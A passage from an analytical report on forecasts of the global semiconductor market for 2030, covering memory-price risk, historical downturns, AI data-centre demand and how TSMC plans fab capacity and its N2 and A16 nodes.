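The TSMC, IDC, DIGITIMES and SEMI forecasts all require growth of 6% to 8% a year after 2026, so the difference between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion comes mostly from their starting points. The DIGITIMES and SEMI figures are also low minimums. When Huang wrote, WSTS already expected a $1.9 trillion market in 2027, which would need to grow only 1.5% a year to reach $2 trillion in 2030.

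Bank of America's September forecast of $3.2 trillion is the real exception. The bank had previously forecast $2.7 trillion, with growth of 14% a year from 2026, which implies a starting point of about $1.6 trillion. Raising the growth rate to 18% accounts for most of the increase. According to 金融界, the bank sees memory shortages and rising prices as a key reason for the industry's faster growth. The bank's forecast rose by 60% in about five months, which makes it a weak basis for planning a factory that will open in 2030.

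McKinsey's base case for 2030 is $1.6 trillion, and its scenarios run from $1.1 trillion, if AI demand disappoints, to $1.8 trillion. McKinsey uses a wider definition of the market than usual, and its total for 2024 was 14% to 23% higher than other estimates. If the same proportion applied in 2030, its base case would be $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion on the usual definition. The forecast is also older than the others, since Bits&Chips (2026) covered it on 6 February.

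McKinsey put memory sales at $220 billion in 2024 and expected memory to supply 31% of the market's $825 billion growth to 2030. That implies memory sales of about $475 billion in 2030, less than half of what WSTS now expects for 2026. Sales of all other chips would come to about $1.1 trillion in 2030, a level WSTS expects them to nearly reach in 2027. McKinsey's total is low by later standards mainly because its memory forecast is low.

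The forecasters also disagree about AI demand for chips. IDC expects data centres of all kinds to buy $843 billion of chips in 2030. A report by SIA and the consultancy Deloitte, summarised in EMSNow's *Powering AI*, forecasts that AI data centres alone will buy up to $1.2 trillion of chips a year by 2028. Higher memory prices may explain part of this difference too, but the SIA report assumes that data centres will be built much faster.

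Other published figures are harder to compare. Gartner has published AI data centres' share of the 2030 market, but its public releases give market totals only up to 2027. Morningstar's *Semiconductor Industry Outlook 2026* forecasts growth of 11% to 19% a year through 2030, which would mean a market of $1.35 trillion to $1.9 trillion if the starting point is 2025 sales of about $800 billion. In its *semiconductor industry outlook*, Deloitte started from the old estimate of $975 billion for 2026 and considered $2 trillion likely by 2036. At that pace, the market would be about $1.3 trillion in 2030.

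*SEMI CEO sees US$3 trillion chip industry by 2035* (Jay Liu, 2026) reports an October interview with SEMI's chief executive, Ajit Manocha, and contains two different figures for 2035. The headline gives $3 trillion, but the article's summary quotes Manocha as calling $2 trillion "entirely achievable". The headline is probably closer to what SEMI expects, because $2 trillion would put the market in 2035 no higher than SEMI's August forecast for 2030.

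### How earlier forecasts fared

Nearly all long-range forecasts made before 2026 were too low. McKinsey in 2022 and ASML in 2024 expected a market of about $1 trillion in 2030. *$1 Trillion by 2030*, from the research firm Yole Group, reached the same figure by assuming growth of 6.8% a year from $672 billion in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *semiconductor industry enters giga cycle as ai infrastructure spending reshapes demand* noted that several later outlooks moved the trillion-dollar mark up to 2028 or 2029, but the market passed it in the first eight months of 2026.

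Forecasts for AI chips were further off. Omdia, another research firm, once expected the market for GPUs and other AI accelerators in data centres to reach $151 billion in 2029, according to ICT Business' *AI to Drive Semiconductor Revenues Past $1 Trillion in 2026*. Gartner put sales of AI processors above $200 billion already in 2025, though the two firms may define the category differently.

The forecasters all failed to foresee the same boom, so their misses count as one error and are only weak evidence that long-range forecasts are usually too low.

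WSTS's short-range forecasts have missed in both directions. In spring 2024, WSTS (2024) forecast sales of $611 billion for that year, and actual sales were 3% higher. In June 2022, it had forecast about $680 billion for 2023, 29% more than the actual $527 billion. Its December 2025 forecast for 2026 now looks far too low, since its latest figure is 85% higher. WSTS members forecast well when sales follow the recent trend but badly when the trend breaks. TechInsights had the same trouble in 2026, when it raised its growth forecast for the year from 26% to 67% in a single quarter, according to its *CPL Biweekly Update* (2026).

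Many forecasters also have a commercial interest in the chip industry. TSMC and ASML sell to the industry, SEMI and SIA represent companies that do, and research firms sell their reports to it. Bank of America named chip stocks it favoured alongside its forecast. Lisa Su, chief executive of the AI hardware maker AMD, has called AI hardware a $1 trillion opportunity by 2030.

This is a good reason to distrust an optimistic forecast, but in recent years the sellers' forecasts were too low. One explanation is that a company that owns factories loses a lot of money if it builds too much because of an inflated forecast. A bank or a trade association would lose less from a bad forecast, so its forecasts deserve more suspicion.

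### Past falls in sales

WSTS's records contain four well-known bad years since 2000, but none of the 2030 forecasts in the table comes with a published path that includes one.

| Year | Sales, previous year to that year | Fall | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $204 billion to $139 billion | 32% | The dot-com boom ended and network companies had bought too much equipment |
| 2009 | $249 billion to $226 billion | 9% | The financial crisis cut spending on electronics |
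| 2019 | $469 billion to $412 billion | 12% | Memory prices collapsed after a shortage |
| 2023 | $574 billion to $527 billion | 8% | Device makers used up chips they had stockpiled during the pandemic |

Memory accounted for most of the decline in chip sales in the two latest downturns. In 2019, memory sales fell by about a third, while all other chip sales fell by less than 2%. In 2023, memory sales fell by nearly 30% and all other chip sales by about 2%.

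Memory made up about a third of the chip market before the 2019 downturn, and WSTS expects it to make up 59% in 2027. If memory sales then fell by a third and nothing else changed, the whole market would shrink by about 20%, its largest annual decline since 2001.

The 2001 downturn is the closest parallel to a collapse in AI spending. The internet had attracted enormous investment in infrastructure, and when the money ran out, equipment orders stopped even though internet use kept growing every year. Chip sales didn't pass their 2000 peak until 2004. A 32% fall like the one in 2001 would leave a market of nearly $1.8 trillion if it started from WSTS's forecast for 2027, or about $1.2 trillion if it started from the 2026 level.

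### Whether AI spending will continue

The argument for a very large chip market in 2030 has five premises: AI spending continues, much of it goes to chips, chipmakers can produce enough of them, prices hold up, and chip sales for other uses don't shrink much.

IDC expected the largest cloud companies to increase capital expenditure by 70% in 2026, to about $600 billion. Bank of America thought they might spend as much as $1.08 trillion on cloud infrastructure in 2027, according to finanzen.net's *KI-Aktien wie NVIDIA, AMD und Co. vor Rally?*. Nvidia's B200 GPU rented for $5.72 an hour in mid-September, according to the same article, and the bank took this as a sign of strong demand for computing.

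The main objection is that the spending could exceed the money available to pay for it. DIGITIMES's chairman said at a company event on 1 December that big technology companies' growing investment was reducing their free cash flow, the cash left after investment, 聯合新聞網 reported. He also said the market was re-examining the returns on AI. A company that has used up its own cash has to borrow or sell shares, and lenders may become unwilling to fund it even while its customers are using more AI. 聯合新聞網's *全球半導體市場規模 明年衝2.59兆美元！WSTS大幅上修預測* (2026), based on a *Nikkei* report, names problems with customers' funding for Nvidia chips as a risk to the WSTS forecast.

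Investors had begun to share these doubts. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters attributed the sharp sell-off on 5 November to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and possible limits on data centres.

Share prices can fall without chip sales falling, and chip sales were at a record in the third quarter. A fund that tracks the PHLX index had also risen 51% in 2026 by September, so it would still be up 13% for the year if it then lost a quarter of its value. But lower share prices make it more expensive for AI companies to raise money, so a long slump could reduce the spending that investors are worried about.

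A deliberate slowdown in AI development is also possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development of advanced AI, with support from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, according to finanzen.net. A slowdown would mostly affect the training of new models. Use of existing models could still grow, and TSMC expects use to be a larger source of growth than training by 2030. Deloitte nevertheless advises chip companies to plan for AI demand that slows or shrinks, because the industry has "placed all its eggs in the AI basket".

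### How much of the money buys chips

According to the SIA and Deloitte report, chips make up more than 95% of the value of a leading AI server rack's contents and more than half the capital cost of an AI data centre. Bank of America thinks worldwide AI investment could triple to more than $3 trillion by the end of the decade, finanzen.net reports. If that figure is annual and half of it is spent on chips, AI chip sales would be $1.5 trillion a year, as much as TSMC forecasts for the whole market.

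Companies can't use those chips without buildings and electricity. Bank of America's analysts describe the AI industry as moving from proving its returns to coping with physical limits, including power. Báo Mới reports that the Democrats' victory in the November US midterm elections made stricter rules on data centres more likely. Such rules could slow construction and reduce demand for chips.

Cloud companies could respond to a strict national limit in the US by building in other countries or replacing old accelerators in existing data centres, but both would take time and neither would fully make up for the limit. WSTS's regional figures don't show how much demand is exposed to US rules, because chipmakers often ship to server factories in Asia that build machines for American data centres. Regulation is still only a prospect, so nobody can sensibly put a dollar figure on the risk.

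Spending on memory is another problem because it leaves less money for other chips. TrendForce forecast that DRAM and NAND could take up 68% of the big cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2027, up from 47% in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable. That would leave 32% for accelerators, CPUs, networking, buildings and power. Cloud companies have little reason to buy memory without the processors to use it, so that split is unlikely to last until 2030. They would have to find more money, use less memory per server or wait for prices to fall.

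### Whether chipmakers can produce enough

ASML's order book suggests that chipmakers want to expand faster than they can. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that the planned supply of its lithography machines for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, according to IO+'s *ASML raises revenue forecast amid sustained AI demand* (2026). ASML was looking for ways to add capacity for 2028 beyond the 30% increase it had already announced. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reported that some customers were interested in ordering machines for 2030.

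Forecasters expect equipment spending to rise quickly. In August, SEMI forecast $220 billion of wafer-fab equipment sales in 2028, up from a mid-year estimate of $200 billion. Bank of America expects $210 billion as early as 2027 and $360 billion in 2030.

Too little equipment would limit how many chips the industry can make, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce sales in dollars, because shortages raise prices, as happened with memory chips in 2026. Oversupply is the larger danger to the market total. If memory makers open many new factories around 2028 just as demand growth slows, prices could fall quickly.

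Forecasters can safely assume scarce chips at high prices or plentiful chips at lower prices. But for a forecast that combines the highest volume with the highest prices to hold, demand must grow faster than supply, even as supply expands greatly.

Trade policy could also reduce supply. About a fifth of ASML's revenue still comes from China, and a US proposal called the MATCH Act would restrict sales of more of its machines there. That would slow chip production in China, though ASML could sell some of the machines elsewhere while demand exceeds supply.

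### Whether prices will hold

Most forecasters who discuss memory prices expect them to fall eventually. In April, Gartner called memory inflation "profound" but said it was not permanent. IDC expects prices to return to normal by 2030 but stay above their level before the AI boom. WSTS's 2026 forecast implies an average memory price nearly four times that of 2025, so prices could halve and still be far above their pre-boom level.

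One argument that memory prices will stay higher is the shift towards HBM, which IDC says costs several times as much per bit to make as ordinary DRAM. But ordinary DRAM and NAND became much more expensive in 2026 too, and their production costs didn't rise nearly as fast. Competition should bring those prices down once there is enough capacity, as it did in 2019.

Outside memory, the main uncertainty about prices is whether Nvidia can keep its high margins, which its customers are trying to avoid by designing their own accelerators. If they succeed, chip revenue could grow more slowly than computing power. There is no public forecast of how much this would reduce the 2030 total.

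### Demand outside AI

IDC expected phone makers to buy fewer chips in 2026 because memory was expensive. It forecast that sales of non-memory chips to them would fall to $89.8 billion. IDC also expected a weak year for car chips because of tariffs, interest rates and energy prices.

A decline in these markets would affect the world total much less than it would affect the companies that depend on them. IDC put 2026 sales of non-memory chips outside data centres at $406 billion. A 10% fall would remove $41 billion, while memory sales have risen by about $800 billion in a year. IDC's 2030 forecast requires growth of less than 3% a year outside data centres, including memory. Of the five premises, this one is the least likely to decide whether the market passes $1.5 trillion.

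### Double ordering and long-term contracts

Orders can exaggerate demand during a shortage. A server maker that needs 100,000 memory modules, but expects its suppliers to deliver only 60% of what it orders, may order 167,000. Or it may place the same order with two suppliers and cancel one later. If many buyers do this, chipmakers see demand that doesn't exist and expand to meet it. When supply improves, the buyers cancel orders and use up their stock, so sales drop below real demand for a while. This happened in the dot-com boom, and in 2001 the network equipment maker Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of stock it couldn't use.

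WSTS counts sales rather than orders, so its figures exclude duplicate orders that buyers cancel. But they do include chips that buyers keep in a warehouse. High prices make large stocks expensive to hold, but buyers who expect prices to rise further have a reason to build them. Outsiders can't tell how much of 2026's sales went into stock. ASML customers' interest in machines for 2030 could reflect strong demand, but it could also reflect companies securing a place in the queue.

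Long-term supply contracts are the industry's best argument that buyers are not ordering the same chips twice, because a buyer that has promised to take and pay for its chips has a strong reason not to order more than it needs. Báo Mới reports that many industry experts think such contracts keep the market stable. Fouquet said that the commitments ASML's customers were securing gave them a good view of future demand, and that they expected demand for their own products to exceed supply through at least 2028.

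Some contracts fix the quantity but leave the price open, so they protect a factory's output but not its revenue. A customer that runs out of money can't pay whatever its contract says, and investors doubt the financing of the AI companies with the largest commitments. The contracts make a sudden collapse in 2027 less likely, but they are much weaker evidence about demand in 2030, since a commitment up to 2028 ends two years earlier. TSMC also checks demand with its customers' customers before it builds.

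### Two scenarios for $1.5 trillion

Suppose that memory sales return to their 2025 level of $230 billion by 2030. For the market to reach $1.5 trillion, everything else would have to come to $1,270 billion, up from the $780 billion that WSTS expects in 2026:

(1,270 ÷ 780)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 13% a year

That growth rate is demanding but possible. It is above the 10% a year in TSMC's annual report and well below the 38% that WSTS expects for 2026. If WSTS is also right that sales outside memory will reach $1,064 billion in 2027, they would need to grow about 6% a year after that.

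This assumption about memory is harsh. If the volume sold grew 15% a year from 2025, it would double by 2030, and sales of $230 billion would mean the average price had halved. Memory has become cheaper per gigabyte over most of its history, so such a fall is conceivable, but it would require a glut or very rapid technical progress.

If WSTS is right about 2027 and memory sales then fall by two-thirds, from $1,535 billion to $512 billion, while all other sales stay flat, the 2030 total would be $1,576 billion, still above TSMC's forecast. Memory sales fell much less, by 40%, between 2021 and 2023.

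The result depends heavily on WSTS's forecast for chips other than memory, which is about $200 billion higher than Gartner's and $250 billion higher than DIGITIMES's. The table shows how far memory sales could fall after 2027 before the total dropped below $1.5 trillion, if sales of all other chips stayed flat.

| Forecast for 2027 | Memory | Everything else | Largest fall in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
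| WSTS, December | $1,535 billion | $1,064 billion | 72% |
| DIGITIMES, December | $1,290 billion | about $810 billion | 47% |
| Gartner, August | $1,076 billion | $864 billion | 41% |

On Gartner's figures, a repeat of memory's fall between 2021 and 2023 would leave the market almost exactly at $1.5 trillion.

Sales of other chips might not stay flat if memory sales fell. Logic sales barely changed when memory sales slumped in 2019 and 2023, but AI data centres now buy large amounts of both, so a cut in AI spending would reduce sales of both. If logic sales fell by a third from WSTS's 2027 forecast of $691 billion, memory sales could fall by only 57% before the total dropped below $1.5 trillion. The market would probably still reach TSMC's forecast if there were only a memory glut, but it might not if AI spending also fell sharply, especially if 2027 sales turn out closer to Gartner's forecast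 than to WSTS's.

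## How TSMC turns expected demand into investment

TSMC has to commit its money long before it knows which forecasts for 2030 are right, whereas forecasters can revise their figures every few months. The company planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, mostly on capacity that will produce few chips before 2028.

### How long a new fab takes

Wei said on TSMC's April call that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. TSMC vice president Bor-Zen Tien told the Hsinchu symposium that the company expects to clear a site and finish the clean room, the dust-free hall where the machines stand, within two years (洪, 2026, *台積電全球擴產18座廠 台灣佔12座之多*). Engineers then install the machines and run test wafers until the process works. Early wafers have more defects, so each good chip costs more until the yield improves.

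A new process node takes even longer. In July, TSMC said that developing one, building capacity for it and ramping it up takes five to seven years.

TSMC's spending in 2026 therefore adds almost no chip supply that year. On the company's January call, Wei said this spending would add a little supply in 2027 and was mainly meant for 2028 and 2029. Until then, TSMC can increase supply mainly by getting more out of its existing fabs, for example by converting 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre production.

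Some fabs seem to take less time to build. In October Wei announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028, less than two years away, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). But 聯合新聞網's *布局擴大 台積電擬赴德州設晶圓廠* reports that the number of factories TSMC plans to build in Taiwan stayed at 13, so the company probably chose a building it had already planned and assigned it to 3-nanometre production.

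### The cost of too much capacity and too little

TSMC pays for most of a fab before selling any wafers from it. It then spreads the cost of the machines over about five years as depreciation, an expense that stays the same whether or not the machines are running. Profits therefore depend heavily on keeping fabs full. Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, said in January that higher prices had only just covered rising costs in recent years, and that high utilisation was one of the real reasons for better margins.

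Even a successful new fab lowers margins at first. TSMC's gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points to 66.4% in the third quarter, mainly because 2-nanometre production was starting up, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

Having too little capacity also costs TSMC money, though the loss is less visible. At that margin, TSMC loses about $660 million of gross profit for every $1 billion of orders it can't fill, and customers may go elsewhere. In April, an analyst noted that Tesla had signed deals with Samsung and suggested that tight capacity was the main reason some customers had gone elsewhere. Wei replied that Tesla was still a customer and agreed that capacity was very tight.

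Customers can't leave TSMC quickly, because a chip designer needs years to adapt its products to another foundry's process. Wei said in July that choosing a foundry was not like buying milk from 7-Eleven. The long switching time also means TSMC can't quickly win back a customer it loses.

Wei has given different answers about how much rivals affect TSMC's plans. In April he said TSMC prepares capacity to meet its customers' demand, not because of competitors. In July he said it considers the competition every time it thinks about the business. The second answer is easier to believe, since a shortage of TSMC wafers gives rivals a good chance to win its customers.

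### A fab approved in 2026

A fab approved in mid-2026 would, by Wei's figures, start production between mid-2028 and mid-2029 and finish its ramp between mid-2029 and mid-2031. It would mainly serve demand from about 2030 onwards, so TSMC has to estimate demand for the same year as Zhang's forecast.

The table uses invented figures to show what happens if the fab opens at the start of 2029 and demand comes either on time or two years late. The fab has $20 billion of machines, which depreciate by $4 billion a year for five years. When full, it earns $8 billion a year before depreciation. The example leaves out the building and the cost of borrowing.

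| Year | Use of the fab, demand on time | Gross profit | Use of the fab, demand two years late | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 50% | $0 | 0% | –$4 billion |
| 2030 | 100% | $4 billion | 0% | –$4 billion |
| 2031 | 100% | $4 billion | 50% | $0 |
| 2032 | 100% | $4 billion | 100% | $4 billion |
| 2033 | 100% | $4 billion | 100% | $4 billion |
| Total | | $16 billion | | $0 |

The delay wipes out five years of profit, but TSMC still has a working fab. From 2034 the fab earns $8 billion a year in both cases, as long as customers still want that node. If the demand never comes, TSMC loses the full $20 billion. If we count only the first five years and assume that demand either arrives on time or never arrives, building the fab has a positive expected profit when the chance of timely demand is above 56%.

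TSMC can reduce the loss by finishing the building but ordering the machines later, because an empty building costs much less than idle machines. Waiting risks losing its place in the queue for machines, since ASML expects demand to exceed its supply in 2027 and 2028. TSMC has kept some of this flexibility in Arizona, where Wei announced another $100 billion of investment in July but gave no firm schedule, saying it would depend on the market and on customers' demand.

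### How TSMC checks demand

TSMC says it assesses demand both "top-down" and "bottom-up", but it does not publish its method. Presumably, "top-down" means estimating how many chips a broad trend such as AI will require, and "bottom-up" means adding up what each customer expects to buy.

Adding up customers' forecasts gives too high a total. "All the truths together is not a truth," Wei said on the July call (TSMC, 2026). He believed each customer was honest, but that all of them were aggressive. If three accelerator designers each expect to win half the market, their forecasts add up to 150% of it, even before anyone orders extra because chips are scarce. TSMC has to reduce the total, and Wei admitted that its judgment might be wrong.

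TSMC therefore also talks to its customers' customers, mainly cloud companies. In January Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, because careless spending on this scale would be "a big disaster" for TSMC. He had spent three or four months asking customers and cloud companies about it. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their business, and he checked their finances and found that the companies were "very rich". When he asked about electricity, one company told him it had begun planning its power supply five or six years earlier and that the bottleneck was silicon from TSMC. TSMC also looked into the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems.

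TSMC later extended its checks to construction sites. Wei said in July that TSMC was following the progress of AI data centres to make sure its chips wouldn't end up in storage. By October it had sent teams to the United States to look at construction and power supply, and Wei called the feedback good, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積前進德州 魏哲家證實已派團隊評估設廠*. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026) cites a June report that work had started on only half of the US data centres due to open in 2026.

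A data centre under construction is better evidence of demand than a forecast, because a customer can't easily fake it. But a data centre being built in 2026 will need chips around 2027, while a fab approved in 2026 has to sell wafers in 2030. For those later years, TSMC depends on the cloud companies' own plans. These companies have a strong incentive to encourage TSMC to expand, because they benefit if it builds too much, while TSMC pays for the idle machines. Their finances can also weaken, because growing investment reduces their free cash flow, as DIGITIMES's chairman pointed out.

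Wei expected very strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but he told analysts in July that he wasn't sure whether it would dip along the way. A dip could produce the late demand in the table even if he is right about the end of the decade.

### The 11-fold rise in accelerator wafers

TSMC's most striking evidence of past demand is that customers will want 11 times as many wafers for AI accelerators in 2026 as in 2022. Over four years, that is growth of about 82% a year:

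11^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 0.82

Reports disagree on the end year, but 2026 is almost certainly correct. Lee, who had TSMC's presentation materials, gives 2026, as do 洪's report of Tien's speech and 陳's account of the Shanghai symposium. Brown, writing for the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS, describes the figure as demand for AI and high-performance computing chips and gives 2027, which would lower the growth rate to about 62% a year. *〈台積技術論壇〉擴產火力全開 全球18座晶圓廠同步建設* (魏, 2026) reports that Tien also gave growth rates for 3-nanometre and packaging capacity from 2022 to 2027, and Brown probably attached that end year to the wrong number.

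The reports give only the ratio between the two years, not the number of wafers. Nearly all of 2022 came before the release of ChatGPT, so the starting point was low. The figure also measures customer demand, which Wei said in October was "still far above our capability today to supply", according to KSAT's *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026).

Other measures of the AI boom grow at different rates:

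| Measure | Growth | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for accelerator wafers | 11-fold | 2022–2026 | 82% |
| Demand for wafers with large chips | 6-fold | 2022–2026 | 57% |
| TSMC's accelerator revenue (target) | about 9- to 10-fold | 2024–2029 | mid-to-high 50s % |
| Computing power of a system (forecast) | 50-fold | 2024–2029 | 119% |

The number of accelerators grows more slowly than the number of wafers if each accelerator needs more silicon. If the average accelerator uses twice as much silicon in 2026 as in 2022, 11 times as many wafers make only 5.5 times as many accelerators, assuming the share that work stays the same.

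TSMC's revenue can grow faster than the number of wafers it sells, because it charges more per wafer for each new node. An analyst estimated in January that TSMC's average wafer price had risen about 20% in each of the previous two years, partly because customers were moving to newer nodes. At that rate, the price would roughly double in four years, so selling 11 times as many wafers would bring in about 23 times the revenue. Prices for accelerator wafers may have risen by more or less than the average.

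Computing power grows fastest because each generation of chips does more work per square centimetre. The 50-fold forecast comes from a TSMC manager's speech in August, reported in 聯合新聞網's *台積電：AI算力需求每年增五倍* (2026). It seems to describe a single system rather than all the world's accelerators. Such a system may contain much more silicon, in which case computing power per wafer would rise less than 50-fold.

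TSMC expects the data-centre capacity added each year to rise from 5 or 6 gigawatts in the past to 30 or 40 gigawatts within a few years. This is a single increase of five to eight times, whereas the article's headline says that demand for AI computing grows fivefold every year.

### How the plans grew during 2026

TSMC raised its sales forecast for 2026 three times and its spending plans twice. The October figures come from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), and the others come from TSMC's earnings calls.

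| Date in 2026 | Expected sales growth in US dollars | Planned capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | close to 30% | $52–56 billion |
| 16 April | above 30% | towards the high end of $52–56 billion |
| 16 July | slightly above 40% | $60–64 billion |
| 15 October | 44% | $60–64 billion |

TSMC spent $40.9 billion in 2025, so the latest plan is an increase of 47% to 56%. New capacity won't necessarily rise by as much, because equipping a 2-nanometre fab costs substantially more than equipping a 3-nanometre fab with the same output. As a share of revenue, spending would rise only slightly, from 33% in 2025 to about 35% in 2026.

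TSMC may not spend all the money it planned to invest in 2026. It spent $40.64 billion in the first nine months, Market Business News reported. To reach its plan, it would have to spend at least $19.4 billion in the last quarter, 40% more than in the third.

TSMC says its spending from 2026 to 2028 will be significantly higher than the $101 billion of the previous three years, but it hasn't published a budget for 2027. Analysts on average expect $75 billion in 2027, while Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, according to SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*.

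TSMC set its long-term targets in January, when it expected total revenue to grow by almost 25% a year from 2024 to 2029, and revenue from AI accelerators by a percentage in the mid-to-high fifties. A few months earlier, it had told analysts that AI growth of more than 40% a year was achievable, according to TSMC's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025).

Growth of 25% a year would take total revenue from about $90 billion in 2024 to $275 billion in 2029. Accelerators brought in roughly $22 billion in 2025. If that revenue grows 57% a year, it will reach about $134 billion in 2029, or nearly half the total.

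The target for total revenue already looks too low. Sales grew 36% in 2025, and growth of 44% in 2026 would bring them to about $176 billion. TSMC would then need to grow only 16% a year to reach $275 billion in 2029. It probably doesn't expect such a slowdown, because it is raising its spending so fast. Wei has said that AI growth is now stronger than the January target, but he hasn't replaced that target.

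### Whether the $1.5 trillion forecast drove the expansion

TSMC's expansion began before it published the forecast, so the publication can't have started it. TSMC built an average of four new factories a year from 2017 to 2024 and moved to nine a year in 2025, when its public forecast for 2030 was still $1 trillion. In January 2026 it said it would increase spending by at least 27%. It announced its plan for three new 3-nanometre fabs on 16 April, six days before Zhang presented the new forecast in Santa Clara.

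The publicity in May didn't change the plans either. At the shareholders' meeting on 4 June, three weeks after the Hsinchu speech, Wei repeated the April forecast of sales growth above 30%, according to Asia Today's *TSMC CEO “AI발 반도체 수요, 향후 수년간 공급 초과할 것”*. Zhang was still presenting the $1.5 trillion forecast on 3 July. On 16 July TSMC raised its spending plan by $8 billion, citing customers' demand, including demand from AI agents. TSMC didn't mention the size of the 2030 chip market in its prepared remarks on the January, April and July calls.

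The forecast could still have influenced decisions inside TSMC before Zhang made it public, since top-down planning needs some estimate of the market. But the forecast includes memory, so it is a poor guide to how many logic wafers to make. TSMC's own target for accelerator revenue is much closer to what a fab planner needs.

The forecast has a clearer role in justifying the investment. TSMC showed it to customers together with its capacity plans, and a customer who believes the market will nearly double has a reason to reserve wafers early. When investors have asked whether the spending is wise, TSMC has mostly talked about its checks with cloud companies.

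Strong AI demand most likely led to both the forecast and the expansion. Liberty Times reported that in April, in California, TSMC had presented its growth rate for 2-nanometre capacity. TSMC's chief executive, Wei, doesn't seem to work from the symposium slides. When an analyst asked him in July whether the symposium's capacity figures still held, he asked whether TSMC had really said that there. After being reminded of the chart, he said the number was now bigger.

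## New capacity for 2-nanometre and A16 chips

At its 2026 symposiums, TSMC gave growth rates and the number of factory phases for its expansion, but not the number of wafers. Most wafer figures in the press are therefore estimates by outsiders.

### Capacity, output and yield

Wafer capacity is the number of wafers a factory can process in a given time, usually a month. The industry often counts "wafer starts", the wafers that enter the production line, because each wafer takes months to finish. A capacity figure may describe what a company plans or what it has already achieved. A factory designed for 30,000 wafers a month might have machines for only 10,000 in its first year.

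Output is the number of wafers a fab finishes, and yield determines how many working chips they contain. For example, a fab with a capacity of 30,000 wafers a month that runs 80% full finishes 24,000. If each wafer has room for 60 large AI chips and 70% of them work, the fab makes about 1 million good chips a month. Raising the yield to 80% would add 144,000 good chips a month without any new machines.

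The number of factories is the roughest measure of the three, because fab phases differ in size and take years to fill with machines. TSMC also gets more wafers from its existing fabs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026), the company uses AI to decide when machines need cleaning, and it has cut the time needed to validate new machines and bring them into mass production by more than 20%.

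### What N2 and A16 change

A transistor has a channel that carries current and a gate that turns the current on and off. In the FinFET transistors of TSMC's earlier nodes, the channel is an upright fin, and the gate touches it on three sides. In N2, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, called nanosheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet. This gives the gate better control, so less current leaks when the transistor is off.

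Jacobs reports in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production* that N2 chips run 10% to 15% faster than N3E chips at the same power, or use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed. N3E is a version of the 3-nanometre node. Transistor density is about 15% higher on N2 for a typical mixed design.

The power saving matters most to designers of AI chips, because many data centres can't easily get more electricity. If each processor uses 25% to 30% less power, the same supply can run 33% to 43% more of them. The gain for a whole data centre is smaller, since memory, networking and cooling also use power.

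A16 keeps N2's nanosheets and changes the wiring. A conventional chip has its power lines and signal lines on the same side of the wafer, where they compete for space. As the wires get narrower, they lose more voltage on the way to the transistors. TSMC's Super Power Rail moves the power lines to the back of the wafer and connects them directly to the transistors through vertical contacts (황, 2026, *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망*). Compared with N2P, an improved N2, A16 is 8% to 10% faster at the same power, or uses 15% to 20% less power at the same speed. It is also 8% to 10% denser.

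Large AI accelerators gain most from backside power because they draw a lot of power and have dense signal wiring. Phone processors gain less, and backside power takes extra design work. In October an analyst asked Wei whether tight electricity supplies would push more customers towards it. He said no, 聯合新聞網 reported, because the choice depends on the product. Some accelerators may use it, but iPhones don't need it.

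### The nodes that follow N2

TSMC announced N2U, A13 and A12 in April. The table shows when it planned to start volume production of each node.

| Node | Volume production | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| N2 | Q4 2025 (started) | First nanosheet transistors |
| N2P | Second half of 2026 | Faster or more efficient N2 |
| A16 | Second half of 2026 | N2P with backside power |
| N2X | 2027 | N2 tuned for the highest clock speeds |
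| N2U | 2028 | 3–4% faster than N2P, or 8–10% less power |
| A14 | 2028 | Second generation of nanosheets |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 shrunk by about 6% in area |
| A12 | 2029 | A14 with backside power |

N2X may matter little. It was still on the April roadmap, but TSMC barely mentioned it at a November workshop in Munich, according to Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*. Hardwareluxx doubts that many customer products will use it. Most customers will probably start on N2P, move to N2U and then go to A14, according to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), which cites the German site ComputerBase. Chip companies can move their N2P designs to N2U without starting again.

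A14, the next large step, offers a 10% to 15% gain in speed or a 25% to 30% saving in power over N2. Wei said in October that customers were preparing more actively for A14 than they had for N2, and that A14 would become the larger node, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積魏哲家：A14客戶參與比2奈米更活躍 將成為比現有N2技術更大的製程節點*. TSMC's growth rate for N2 and A16 capacity excludes A14, so it leaves out part of the advanced capacity due in 2028.

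### Nine phases a year

TSMC is building or converting nine fab phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of about four, according to Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware doesn't specify whether the nine include packaging plants, but Lee's account of TSMC's slides includes them.

Lee's version is more likely to be right, because TSMC often counts chip fabs and packaging plants together. On TSMC's July call, Wei told an analyst that the "four or more" extra fabs in Arizona included packaging. The 13 fabs that TSMC is building in Taiwan also include packaging plants.

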